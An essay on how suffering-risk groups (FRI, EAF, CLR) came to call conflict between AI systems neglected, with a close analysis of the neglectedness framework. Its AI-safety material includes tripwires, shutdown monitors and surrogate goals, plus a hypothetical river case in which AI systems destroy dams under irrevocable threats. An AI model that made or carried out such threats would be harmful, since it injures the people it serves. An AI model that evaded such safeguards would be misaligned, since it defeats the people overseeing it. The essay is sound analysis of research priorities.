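# How suffering-risk organisations judged AI alignment well staffed and conflict between AI systems neglected, 2016–2020

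## The organisations and the two kinds of AI safety work they compared

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the danger that some event will cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". The phrase comes from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). Between 2016 and 2020 a small group of researchers, first in Switzerland and Berlin and then in London, came to treat reducing s-risks as their main task. They focused mainly on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and by 2019 particularly on conflict between AI systems, which they called neglected.

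The group worked under three names. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a Swiss charity. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. EAF's research arm, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020.

### What counts as an s-risk

CLR's definition uses "significant" to mean significant relative to the suffering one should expect in the future, counting only suffering that somebody's actions could affect.

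This wording dates from around the turn of 2020. Max Daniel's *S-risks* (2017) used an older one, which required the suffering to be severe, cosmic in scope and far greater than all suffering on Earth so far. A large civilisation could easily exceed that threshold. In December 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk, then still EAF, posted the preface to a new research agenda, and readers discussed the definition in the comments. One asked whether it covered a humanity that settles a great many planets and makes each of them roughly like Earth today. The old wording seems to cover this case, although no single planet is worse than ours. Another reader observed that an intergalactic civilisation could meet the old definition by spending 0.01 per cent of its resources on simulations with suffering inhabitants. An EAF researcher replied that the foundation was reconsidering the definition, and the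 new wording followed in the same thread. Under it, the many-Earths case qualifies only if its suffering is large compared with what one should expect from the future anyway.

CLR also added the new wording to texts it had already published. Althaus and Gloor's article is marked as published in September 2016 and last edited in August 2019, but it calls CLR by a name the organisation adopted only in 2020. The article may therefore not accurately reflect what the group thought in 2016. The page with Daniel's talk gives the new definition at the top, while the talk itself still uses the old one.

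An s-risk differs from an existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction need not involve much suffering, and a future that most people would consider good can still contain an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones, or ten billion for every unhappy one.

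### Why they looked to AI

FRI was committed to suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give much more weight to reducing suffering, especially intense suffering, than to other goals. People with these views turned their attention to AI because of how far its effects might reach. DiGiovanni writes in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that a powerful AI system might settle space, run computations on an enormous scale and keep the same goals for a very long time. Any suffering that its goals permitted could therefore spread widely and last. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds can suffer, but if they can, the number of sufferers could exceed anything in history.

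Daniel described three ways this might come about. Somebody might want suffering for its own sake, though Daniel thought that evil intent accounted for only a tiny part of the worry. An AI with an unrelated goal might cause suffering by accident, for example by running simulations with sentient inhabitants to learn something useful. Or agents competing for the same resources might cause suffering through conflict, even if every one of them dislikes it. The group later specialised in this third possibility.

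### From Basel to London

FRI began in July 2013. An older team page of the Center on Long-Term Risk lists Jonas Vollmer as a co-founder. According to the Center's *Transparency* page, volunteers did all the work that year, so FRI had no expenses to report. Its activities later took place under two Swiss associations, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland. In November 2015, the Effective Altruism Foundation took over all of GBS Switzerland's activities and its funds.

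EAF and its two predecessors spent about 1.1 million Swiss francs in 2015, only 6.5 per cent of it on FRI. They spent more on Sentience Politics, which ran political campaigns on behalf of animals, and gave 65 per cent of the total to other charities as grants. EAF also raised money for charities from professional poker players and built the effective altruism community in the German-speaking countries. In 2016 it started a ballot initiative to make the city of Zurich give a percentage of its budget to effective development charities.

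Althaus and Gloor's article appeared in the same year. Gloor was still publishing for FRI in 2017, and Althaus later became president of EAF's board. The idea reached a larger audience in 2017, when Daniel presented it on FRI's behalf at an effective altruism conference in Boston.

That year EAF also began to shed its other work. Its *Annual Review 2017* admits that the foundation had grown too fast, without adequate long-term planning in some areas. EAF spun off Sentience Politics as two independent organisations and rewrote its vision statement to give special attention to s-risks. Its plan for 2018, published in December 2017, gave FRI a third of the budget, the largest share of any project. Tobias Baumann, listed as an FRI researcher in the 2017 review, published *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* on 20 February 2018, according to the *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*.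 He later co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, another organisation concerned with s-risks.

By the end of 2018 the change was nearly complete, and the Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) described its focus as reducing the worst s-risks from advanced AI. It was handing most of its community building to other organisations and local groups, and it expected to end the Zurich initiative. EAF would continue fundraising for other charities but did not plan to prioritise expanding that work. Donors could no longer reserve a gift for FRI or the poker project, since every donation now supported the whole programme. Stefan Torges became Co-Executive Director alongside Vollmer that year.

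EAF had its office in Berlin at that point. It moved to London in late 2019, to attract and keep staff and to be nearer to researchers there and in Oxford. In December it published *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the research agenda whose preface had set off the discussion of definitions. Its author was Jesse Clifton, a recent recruit who became Research Director. ("Transformative" AI means, roughly, AI powerful enough to change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did.)

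The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced its new name on 6 March 2020. It called the FRI brand "confusing and grandiose" for so small a group, and noted that the United Kingdom restricts the use of the word "institute". People also confused EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The group deliberately left "suffering" out of the new name because it had found that academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. The legal entities kept the name EAF, so documents from 2020 and 2021 may use either EAF or CLR for what was in practice one organisation. CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and EAF ceased operations in 2025.

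The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still works on conflict between AI systems. Its *Summer Update 2026* describes two lines of research. One is about the personas that language models take on. The other is about "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. CLR's *Research* page says that Clifton's agenda still influences the second. Clifton was CLR's Executive Director until January 2025 and, as of 2026, sits on its board of trustees with Daniel, Torges and Baumann.

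### Alignment and conflict

Single-system alignment is work on making one AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. Researchers try, for instance, to interpret how large neural networks work internally, or to design training in which humans can supervise a system more capable than they are. Multi-agent conflict covers costly fights between AI systems, or between humans and AI systems acting for them, as well as threats made or carried out in such conflicts. In his agenda, Clifton asks, among other things, how these systems could make commitments that others believe, and whether today's learning systems can learn to cooperate when each has a reason not to.

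A hypothetical case shows the difference. Two neighbouring states share a river, and each has put an AI system in charge of its dams and its negotiations over water. Each system does what its government wants, which is to secure as much water as it can. Each could also destroy the other state's dams. Both governments would much rather divide the river than lose their dams. But each system irrevocably commits to attack unless it gets a certain share, to strengthen its bargaining position, and the two shares add up to more water than the river has. Both systems attack and destroy the dams, and both states end up with less water than if they had divided the river.

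Nobody lost control of an AI in this example, which serves only to define the terms. One could object that a system that really understood its government's wishes would never have bound itself in that way, and much depends on whether the objection is right.

The conflict on the river is a bargaining failure because some agreement would have left each party better off. Wars between humans are often bargaining failures too. DiGiovanni argues that, to the extent that very capable AI systems can be modelled as rational players in game theory, the known causes of war between rational human parties would also apply to them. They might end up in conflict despite having an incentive to avoid it.

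In this literature, a threat is an announcement that one party will do something harmful unless another complies, where the harm serves mainly as pressure. Daniel's talk opens with an example from the television series *Black Mirror*. An operator wants a digital copy of a human mind to run a smart home, but the copy refuses. He speeds up her experience of time, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He does this to make her obey, not because he enjoys her suffering. Threats bear on s-risks because they can exploit concern about suffering. Althaus and Gloor point out that if one side in a dispute is compassionate and the other is not, the second can threaten to cause what the first most wants to prevent. The danger is greatest when the first side refuses and the second carries out the threat.

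One proposed defence is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra, harmless goal meant to draw threats away from what the AI's principals (the people it acts for) value. Suppose one of the river systems also treats the loss of a certain painted buoy as if it were the loss of a dam. The other side can then threaten the buoy instead, and if talks break down and it carries out the threat, the dam is unharmed. For this to work, the system has to give way to threats against the buoy about as readily as it would have given way to threats against the dam. Otherwise the other side has good reason to go back to threatening the dam.

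A fail-safe measure has the broader purpose of making an AI cause less suffering if the attempt to control it fails. Daniel gives a toy example that fits this description, though he doesn't use the term. If a superintelligent AI shut down by default after 1,000 years, that would do little to prevent human extinction, but it would keep suffering from continuing indefinitely. In another kind of failure, which CLR's researchers call a near miss, training almost succeeds, but the AI gives great weight to suffering and tries to increase it instead of reducing it. DiGiovanni cites a low-stakes precedent at the AI company OpenAI, where a bug led a language model to maximise the outputs that people rated poorly instead of minimising them.

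The group's broadest category, worst-case AI safety, covered both kinds of work being compared. It meant technical safety work aimed at preventing s-risks, whether or not the AI is aligned. In its plan for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation listed two questions in this category: which approaches, including those alignment researchers were already pursuing, would do most to prevent dystopian outcomes, and how to keep superintelligent AIs from causing suffering in conflicts.

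The boundaries between the smaller categories were also unclear. The Effective Altruism Foundation's plan for 2019 gave surrogate goals as its example of a fail-safe measure, but a year later Clifton's agenda treated them as a peaceful bargaining mechanism. The 2019 plan also listed both preventing AI conflict and studying alignment approaches as areas in which FRI hoped to make progress. When a reader asked how this research differed from that of other organisations concerned with the long-term future, EAF said the difference was its philosophical focus, which in practice meant a focus on conflict involving AI systems.

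## What "neglected" means and how it is measured

Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* argued for such work under the headings of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Effective altruists use these three criteria to decide where one more person or dollar would do the most good. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* page. GiveWell Labs later became the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

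### The three factors

The funder Coefficient Giving defines the three criteria informally in *Strategic Cause Selection*. Importance depends on how many individuals an issue affects and how deeply, neglectedness on whether the issue already gets adequate attention and resources, and tractability on whether more funding can contribute to significant progress.

Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford University developed a quantitative version in late 2014. The standard statement of it is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. (80,000 Hours is an organisation that advises people on careers that do good.) Each factor is a ratio:

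- Scale, or importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Solvability, or tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. In a 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt conceded that this is mathematically trivial. Splitting the quantity up is useful because the parts are easier to estimate than the whole.

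The neglectedness factor equals one divided by the total resources in a field. One recruit enlarges a field of five people by 20 per cent and a field of 100 by 1 per cent, whatever the two fields are about. The factor therefore does not measure whether the work is useful, which is assessed under scale and solvability.

Some people instead call an area neglected when they mean that it ought to get more resources, so Cotton-Barratt prefers "uncrowdedness". *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* defines neglectedness as the good that an additional person would do, but all three factors together are meant to measure that. Multiplying neglectedness in this sense by importance therefore counts importance twice.

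*Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017), which CLR includes in its own list of research, distinguishes three senses of "neglected". A cause may be neglected because more resources would allow promising work to go ahead, because you care about it much more than society does, or because few people and little money go to it now. Oesterheld argues that only the first matters in itself. The other two are easier to measure, but they are proxies, and it is difficult to translate them into an estimate of what more work would achieve. A group that gives special weight to suffering could call AI conflict neglected because society cares too little about it, without having counted how many people work on it.

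### Diminishing returns

A head count is informative only if extra work achieves less as more people do it. The usual reason to expect this is that people take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt's example is that the first book on superintelligence matters much more than the 101st. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives figures from global health. In the 2000s, expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Large funders have since funded most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved.

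Effective altruists usually assume that returns diminish logarithmically, which means that every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. Cotton-Barratt argues for this in *Areas of endeavour*. The paper treats a research field as a collection of separate problems, with about as many that take one year of work as take ten years or a hundred. It assumes that hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each batch takes ten times as much work as the one before but is worth about the same. Total value therefore rises by about the same amount each time total effort grows tenfold, which makes the returns logarithmic.

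In symbols, x researchers produce value k·ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant that varies by field. The slope is k/x, so one more researcher adds about k/x. This is the three-factor formula again, with k as scale times solvability and 1/x as neglectedness.

The numbers in this example are invented. Alignment has 100 researchers and conflict between AI systems has five. The table shows how much a newcomer adds to each field under three sets of assumptions, where k is the constant for alignment.

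| Assumptions | Newcomer to alignment adds | Newcomer to conflict adds | Advantage of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fields have the same constant | k/100 | k/5 | 20 times |
| The constant for conflict is a twentieth as large | k/100 | k/100 | none |
| Same constant, but 45 people in related academic fields also count towards conflict | k/100 | k/50 | 2 times |

The twentyfold advantage depends entirely on the constants being equal, and the head count is no evidence that they are. If solving conflict would do a tenth as much good as solving alignment, and doubling the staff would solve half as large a share of the problem, then the constant for conflict is a twentieth as large and the advantage disappears. Gaps of that size are not unusual. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, treats a hundredfold range in tractability as normal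 and adds that one cause can easily be 300 times larger in scale than another.

Even with equal constants, 80,000 Hours would consider a factor of 20 a close call. It scores problems on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, so a factor of 20 is worth 2.6 points, and it treats differences of three points or less as close because the estimates are so rough.

The expression k/x is also an approximation, and it overstates the smaller field's advantage. The exact gain from a sixth conflict researcher is k·ln(6/5), or 0.18k, against just under 0.01k for the 101st alignment researcher, a ratio of about 18. The ratio falls further when several people join at once, which is closer to the situation of an organisation building a research team. Ten newcomers would add 1.1k to conflict and 0.095k to alignment, a ratio between 11 and 12.

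### Whom and what to count

In the last row of the table, the advantage drops from 20 to 2 because the count now includes people whose work is only incidentally relevant to conflict, such as game theorists who study bargaining. The amount of research is unchanged. Anyone estimating neglectedness has to decide whether to count such people.

80,000 Hours usually leaves outside researchers out of the count, since their contribution is hard to measure, and adjusts its estimate of solvability instead. If outsiders have already tried many of the promising approaches, doubling the dedicated staff will solve less of the problem. The two methods give the same result when applied consistently. If all 50 people are counted, a newcomer adds k/50. If only the five dedicated researchers are counted, doubling their number raises the total effort by a tenth, so the constant falls from k to k/10. A newcomer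 adds a fifth of that, which is k/50. Leaving out the 45 academics but keeping the constant at k would overstate the newcomer's contribution.

One could also give the academics partial weight. If each counts as a third of a dedicated researcher, they add 15 people, which gives conflict a total of 20 and an advantage of 5. But alignment also has researchers in neighbouring fields, such as machine learning and computer security. If 400 of them and all the academics counted in full, alignment would have 500 people and conflict 50, and the advantage would be 10. A count that includes neighbouring researchers for only one of the two fields is worthless as a comparison.

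Counting people and counting money can also give different results. 80,000 Hours' scoring table treats ten full-time staff as equivalent to $1 million a year, or $100,000 a person. Suppose that the five conflict researchers cost $100,000 each, while the 100 alignment researchers cost $500,000 each because they need a lot of computing power. Alignment then has 20 times as many people as conflict and 100 times as much money. 80,000 Hours recommends using whichever measure shows the most resources, which here would be money.

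That rule can mislead somebody choosing a career. In a critique of the framework on the EA Forum, Feng points out that a well-funded area may still lack people with the right skills. Funders can move money quickly, but researchers take years to train. Another qualified person might therefore achieve much more in such an area than another grant.

How neglected a field looks also depends on the period over which resources are counted. A bed net against malaria lasts about two years, so it makes sense to compare what donors spend on nets within two years. For a one-off solution such as a malaria vaccine, 80,000 Hours considers the resources that have gone into the research over its entire history. Research on alignment or conflict seems closer to the vaccine, so x should be accumulated years of work. A field that has 100 people today but had ten until recently is less crowded than its current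 staff suggests.

Baumann noted that future work also matters, because a newcomer may only do early what somebody else would have done later. If conflict research will grow from five people to 50 anyway, the newcomer's lasting contribution is closer to k/50 than to k/5, unless having the results early is itself valuable. If alignment grows from 100 to 1,000 people in the same period, the ratio is again 20. The relevant comparison is between the two fields at the time somebody needs the results.

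A field can be neglected in absolute terms or relative to another field. Coefficient Giving's figures for health show how much the two can differ. The world spends about $800 million a year on tuberculosis research and over $80 billion on cancer research, although cancer causes only about eight times as many deaths. Tuberculosis is therefore neglected relative to cancer, but not relative to lead poisoning. Until 2024, efforts against lead received only $10–15 million a year from philanthropists, and tuberculosis attracted about a hundred times more.

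80,000 Hours' neglectedness scores run from 0, for a problem with a million full-time staff, to 12, for a problem with one or none. In the invented example, alignment has 100 researchers and scores 8, while conflict has 5 and scores 10.6. Both fields are tiny compared with medicine or climate research, but alignment has 20 times as many researchers as conflict. Someone can consistently hold that alignment needs many more people and that the next person should work on conflict.

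*Everything is neglected* argues that absolute claims of neglectedness are nearly useless to donors, because almost every cause has less money than it could use. Comparisons are no better if the writer can choose a well-funded related cause to compare against. The essay recommends comparing only the options a donor is actually choosing between. That seems right for an individual or a small group, and it fits Cotton-Barratt's distinction between marginal priority, which is about the next unit of resources, and absolute priority, which is about how much the world should spend in total.

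A relative claim still depends on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, and that anyone with a motive could exploit this. Suppose the 100 alignment researchers are spread evenly over 20 topics. Each topic then has five people, as many as conflict. If the constant k is also divided by 20, the result doesn't change, since (k/20)/5 = k/100. The comparison misleads only when someone combines the head count of a narrow topic with the importance of a broad one. The same mistake is possible with conflict between AI systems, if the five people study one kind of threat and the constant covers every war that AI systems might fight.

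### Where the logarithm may fail

The formula k/x must break down as a field's resources approach zero, because it implies that the first researcher on a topic does infinite good. Cotton-Barratt proposed it only for "a reasonable range" of resources and warned that it could fail near the beginning or end of a field.

Returns may also diminish more slowly than a logarithm implies. In one of Cotton-Barratt's models, researchers cannot tell easy problems from hard ones and work on all of them in parallel. Doubling the resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 then cuts the marginal value by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. Cotton-Barratt doubted that real fields behave like this, but if marginal value fell with the square root of the number of researchers, conflict's twentyfold advantage would shrink to about 4.5-fold.

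Returns may increase at first, which is a more troubling possibility for a field of five people. They may have no experienced supervisor to learn from and no journal whose reviewers know the subject, and they must work out which questions are worth asking before they can answer any. Feng describes returns in many areas as S-shaped: early investment achieves little while people cover fixed costs and learn, then gains come rapidly, and returns diminish only after that. 80,000 Hours expects diminishing returns in most broad areas but allows that returns can increase when fewer than 100 people work on an issue. The invented conflict field is well below that threshold, and alignment is only just at it.

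Suppose, as a toy model, that a small field's output depends on how many pairs of researchers can discuss each other's work. The sixth researcher adds five pairs and the tenth adds nine, so the tenth contributes more. Under the logarithmic formula, the sixth would contribute nearly twice as much as the tenth.

Some research examines whether scientists work this way. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, modelled academic research groups and concluded that a group's quality depends more on interaction between its members than on their average calibre. They advised small groups to strive for a critical mass. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) applied the model to British groups in statistics and operational research, with two size thresholds. A group is vulnerable below the lower threshold, and extra members improve its quality more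 slowly above the upper one.

Other evidence is weaker or points the other way. *Academic research groups* (2015), which defends the same model, acknowledges that multiple citation analyses had found no sign of a critical mass, and it puts the threshold for one subject at only one or two people. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) found that papers per author rise only very slightly as physics, mathematics and economics grow. One of its estimates implies that doubling the number of authors multiplies the number of papers by about 2.1. But those fields have vastly more than five people, and a count of papers is a poor measure of the good they do. None of this research shows whether a new field such as AI conflict has a threshold, or where it would lie.

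Early work also has an advantage that the toy model leaves out. The first attempt at a problem may reveal that it is much easier than people thought. For this reason, 80,000 Hours doubts that returns increase, even at very small scales. Coefficient Giving likewise reports that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far.

Some work, though, may do little good until it is complete. Surrogate goals might be an example, since a version that only half works could leave an AI's principals as exposed to threats as before.

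William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a version of the framework that doesn't assume diminishing returns. According to the EA Forum page, they replace neglectedness with "leverage", meaning the effect that existing work on a problem has on the value of further work. Leverage can rise with the number of people already in a field. When it does, the fact that a field has only five researchers is a reason to expect less from a sixth who joins alone, and possibly much more from ten who join together.

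## What the organisations said was neglected, document by document

Between June 2016 and December 2019, researchers at FRI or close to it called their subject neglected in at least six texts. They did not count the people working on it in any of them. Over those years they changed what they called neglected and what they compared it with.

### Fail-safe measures and s-risks, 2016–2017

In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) listed what would have to go right for advanced AI to bring about a utopia. The right people would have to build the system that gained a decisive lead over its competitors, and they would need to know which values to give it and how to do so. They might also need to solve problems in decision theory and guard against failures that are hard to foresee. Gloor hoped the people attempting this would succeed, but since they were already aiming for the best outcome,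 he thought somebody else should guard against the worst.

Gloor called this whole approach to AI safety neglected, and fail-safe measures in particular. He compared it with "classical" AI safety, which he described as having to get everything right. His only evidence was his remark that others were aiming for the best case, and he didn't say who they were or how many.

Gloor found the neglect odd because people with very different moral views agree that creating vast amounts of suffering would be terrible, so a difference in values couldn't explain why so few people worked on preventing it. The only explanation he offered was that FRI had been too absorbed in whether AI safety work as a whole was good or bad for reducing suffering. He had come to think that question less important, since AI safety is broad enough for people to pick out the parts that help.

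Gloor also ranked some of the options by how neglected they were. FRI and other effective altruists had thought a great deal about improving the values that a well-controlled AI would carry out, but less about near misses. For near misses, he proposed solving the worst problems first, for example by asking which way of specifying an AI's values was least likely to end very badly. An alignment researcher could take up that question without changing fields, so part of what Gloor called neglected was alignment work.

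The report lists war between AI systems as the last of three ways in which an uncontrolled AI might cause suffering, after worker programs that can suffer and simulations of evolution detailed enough to contain sentient minds. Gloor imagined AIs spreading through space and fighting over resources where they meet. This scenario requires life to be fairly common in the universe. He acknowledged that the AIs might compromise instead but did not discuss how they would bargain, and none of his proposals dealt with threats between them.

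CLR later reissued Gloor's report under its own name, keeping the June 2016 date and the passages on neglectedness. It changed the subtitle, which had suggested that fail-safe measures "might be our top intervention".

By September 2016 the claim had become broader. In their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Althaus and Gloor called reducing s-risks in general a neglected priority, whether humans or AI systems might cause them. CLR has edited the article since, so its exact wording in 2016 is uncertain. An apparently older abstract of the article uses the phrase "risks of astronomical suffering" and already calls these risks neglected. The LessWrong Wiki's *Suffering risk* repeats the article's main claim about who was doing the work, but names FRI where the article now names CLR. The claim of neglect therefore predates the change of name from FRI to CLR. The article's use of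 "worst-case AI safety" may be a later addition, since Baumann introduced that phrase in 2018 as his own label.

Many of the reasons Althaus and Gloor gave for the neglect of s-risks were psychological. People avoid thinking about vast suffering. They overestimate the chances of good events and tend to believe what they would like to be true. Working to prevent dystopias requires thinking about them regularly, which can be demotivating or even depressing, whereas working towards a utopia is inspiring. Preventing extinction also appeals to self-interest, because it protects one's own life and family. The victims of an s-risk may be strange or small minds in the distant future, and few people feel much for them.

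Althaus and Gloor also pointed to errors of reasoning. Each route to astronomical suffering may sound far-fetched, but only one has to happen, and people are bad at judging the probability that at least one of many events will occur. Some well-known effective altruists had told them privately that they expected the future to hold a million times more happiness than suffering. Althaus and Gloor thought nobody who took unknown risks seriously could be so confident.

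All of this is a reason to expect neglect, but it doesn't establish that the neglect exists or how large it is. It also doesn't give a particular reason to expect neglect of conflict, because the same biases would discourage people from thinking about any cause of astronomical suffering, including accidents and near misses, and people have always been willing to study war.

Althaus and Gloor wrote that CLR was the only organisation to have made s-risks its main focus. They added in a footnote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford also put "significant effort" into reducing s-risks. They thanked Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman in particular for helping to identify these risks. Even so, they wrote, s-risks received only a very small portion of all the effort going into the long-term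 future.

The footnote considerably weakens the claim, because if other institutes put significant effort into s-risks, the number of organisations focused mainly on them is a poor guide to how much work was going on. The LessWrong Wiki also mentions the Sentience Institute, which tries to widen the range of beings that people care about, and treats this as another way to reduce s-risks. The article still describes CLR as the only organisation focused mainly on s-risks, which is now out of date because Baumann's Center for Reducing Suffering works on them too.

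Daniel was more careful in his 2017 talk. He presented a deliberately flawed argument that because the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, and s-risks are the worst risks, we should prevent s-risks. He said the argument fails because it leaves out how probable, tractable and neglected s-risks are. He judged them "clearly not totally neglected", since work on AI safety and AI policy can reduce them, and some of what MIRI and FHI were doing arguably counted.

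Daniel thought s-risks got much less attention than extinction risk. As evidence, he said he had seen people treat "existential risk" as if it meant only extinction. He also said that FRI was, as far as he knew, the only effective altruist organisation explicitly focused on s-risks. Both are an insider's impressions, but the second is better evidence, because effective altruism had so few research organisations in 2017 that someone in Daniel's position could know them all.

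Daniel then separated work that happens to reduce s-risks from work aimed specifically at them, and thought the second kind was especially neglected. Much of AI safety helped reduce s-risks to some extent, but only one small organisation worked specifically on reducing them. He thought that easy opportunities might remain because nobody had designed the wider AI safety work with s-risks in mind.

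He also said that s-risks got less attention "than is warranted". That is a judgement about how much attention they deserve, which Cotton-Barratt wanted to keep separate from how much they get.

Daniel listed conflict as the third route to an s-risk and didn't suggest that it was more neglected than accidents. FRI described its own work just as broadly in this period. In *Our Mission*, Gloor wrote that it ranged from ethics, consciousness and game theory to global cooperation and AI safety.

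### Worst-case AI safety and Gloor's change of mind, 2018

In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* (2018), Baumann made the strongest claim of the period, that worst-case AI safety was "about as neglected as it gets". He argued that relatively few people worked on AI safety at all and most of them worked on alignment, so worst-case work probably still offered easy opportunities. He also expected this work to remain neglected.

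Baumann gave no figures and cited no source for this. He could reasonably say it from experience, since the field was so small that a researcher in it could have known what most of the others were doing. But worst-case safety also looked neglected partly because he defined it narrowly, as technical measures only. His definition excluded international cooperation to prevent arms races, AI policy research and moral advocacy, although he wasn't sure that technical work was more valuable than these.

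Baumann's definition of worst-case safety gave conflict a much larger place than Gloor's report did. The first aim was to stop advanced AI from creating suffering as a means to its other goals, and the second was to stop conflicts involving AI systems from escalating into something terrible. Baumann divided the second aim into two parts. Other agents should have no reason to extort an AI by threatening to do great harm, and the AI should not make or carry out such threats itself.

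The concrete proposals, however, still had much in common with those of 2016. Baumann collected them in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*. One was to train a separate neural network to detect actions that would cause great suffering and shut the AI down if necessary. Another was a tripwire that offers an AI a tempting but forbidden opportunity, such as gaining power by extortion, and destroys the AI if it accepts. A third built on a setup in which one team of AIs tries to convince a human judge that a plan is good and a second team argues that it is flawed. Baumann wanted to add another team to argue that the plan would cause an s-risk.

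He called the concept "so far mostly theoretical" and said that many, perhaps all, of the suggestions on the list might prove infeasible. He also said that most of them were not original. Tripwires came from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the use of adversarial training came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. The tools were largely those of ordinary AI safety, but hardly anybody had applied them to suffering. So "about as neglected as it gets" was true of the purpose but less obviously true of the work, since a researcher who improved adversarial training for other reasons would also have made the s-risk version easier to build.

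Baumann considered the choice between alignment and worst-case safety mainly a question of values, so he didn't expect neglectedness to settle it. People who put preventing severe suffering first would favour worst-case safety, while people who place great value on a utopian future would tend to favour alignment.

One comment under the post is evidently by Gloor, since its writer refers to ideas he himself had suggested two years earlier in FRI's report on suffering-focused AI safety. He now considered most of them inapplicable and far too "clumsy" compared with the most promising approaches to alignment, and he disliked many of Baumann's proposals for similar reasons. Tentatively, he most wanted more research on bargaining, on threats and the decision theory related to them, and on surrogate goals. He also favoured finding safe ways to use AI for "pivotal acts" before anybody had fully specified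 human values. (A pivotal act is an intervention large enough to change the whole strategic situation, for instance by ending an AI arms race.) He thought progress on these subjects was much more likely to reduce s-risks than other alignment-related research was.

This is the clearest record of the turn towards conflict, and it contains no argument from neglectedness. Gloor had changed his mind about which ideas were good. In 2016 he had recommended fail-safe measures partly because they were neglected. By 2018 he thought most of his own examples were unworkable, and poor ideas can be the reason an area is neglected.

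Gloor also counted bargaining and threats among alignment-related topics, so the choice he described in this comment was between parts of alignment research, broadly understood, rather than between two fields with separate head counts. The comment is only a few informal paragraphs, though, and shouldn't be given too much weight. Gloor said that much work remained to disentangle the questions in this area, and he invited people who understood alignment well to contact him.

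In a 2018 essay, Gloor discussed at greater length what people should work on if they mainly want to prevent bad outcomes. He judged alignment work probably positive, because an AI with compassionate goals would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid creating suffering, for example by running fewer or less detailed simulations. But progress on alignment might also make near misses more likely, and the worst of those could contain more suffering than a typical outcome with an unaligned AI. On balance, he thought alignment work was roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers paid little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they took great care to avoid them.

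Gloor also recommended AI policy very highly. He thought that basic research on bargaining and decision theory could be highly effective, and gave MIRI as an example of an organisation doing it, so in 2018 he knew of relevant work outside EAF. He based his conclusions on what each kind of work would achieve rather than on how many people were doing it.

### Conflict, 2018–2019

By the end of 2018, preventing conflict involving AI systems was first among the areas where the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wanted to make progress. When it asked for donations, though, it still called s-risks in general "neglected". It told donors with suffering-focused values that supporting its work was their best bet for improving the long-term future. It said other donors might contribute because they thought s-risks were "particularly neglected in EA given their expected tractability" or because they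 were unusually pessimistic about the future. EAF considered neglectedness the stronger reason.

EAF was comparing s-risks with other causes that effective altruists support. It left donors to decide whether s-risks were neglected and gave them no figures to help. The phrase "given their expected tractability" also makes this a claim about how much attention s-risks ought to have had, so counting researchers would not have been enough to test it.

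EAF's statements about its finances suggest that money wasn't the main shortage. Its funding had improved so much that it told undecided donors this was a reason to give elsewhere that year. It did not know how many opportunities existed outside EAF to fund the research it wanted. It also planned to support independent researchers, but noted that the value of doing so depended partly on how many were qualified and motivated to work on its questions, which it would review after six and twelve months. EAF evidently had no reliable count of potential researchers, let alone of people already working on conflict. Its position resembles the case Feng described, in which an area has money but lacks people with the right skills.

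When a reader asked what set EAF's research apart, EAF named its focus on conflict and recommended Gloor's essay as background. The essay explains why someone worried about suffering might want research on bargaining, but it doesn't show that other organisations were neglecting the subject.

The explicit claim that conflict was neglected came in December 2019, in the preface to Clifton's agenda. After naming the same three routes to s-risks as Daniel, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that s-risks from conflict were "among the most important, tractable, and neglected of these". "These" refers to s-risks, so the Center was comparing s-risks from conflict with those from malevolence and accidents, not with alignment.

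The preface uses the same three adjectives to describe the agenda's purpose, which was to present the most important, tractable and neglected technical research directions for reducing s-risks. This comparison is wider and could include parts of alignment, since aligning an AI might prevent it from causing suffering by accident. But it still ranks research only by its value for reducing s-risks, so somebody mainly worried about extinction could accept the ranking without changing their priorities.

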